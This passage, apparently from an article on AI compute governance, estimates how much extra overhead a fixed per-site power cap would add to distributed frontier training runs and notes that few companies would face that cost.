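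A fixed cap would add more overhead as training runs grow. Kryś and colleagues cite projections that the largest runs will need 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Under a 118-megawatt cap, a 946-megawatt run occupies eight sites and a 5-gigawatt run occupies 42. With g = 0.2, the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 2.1. To finish on time, the larger run would need about 108 sites and nearly 13 gigawatts. There is little reason to trust that g would still be 0.2 with 108 replicas.

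Few organisations would face that cost. Transformer reports research suggesting that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity, across all their locations, to train frontier models. A developer whose whole run fits under the cap would pay nothing extra.
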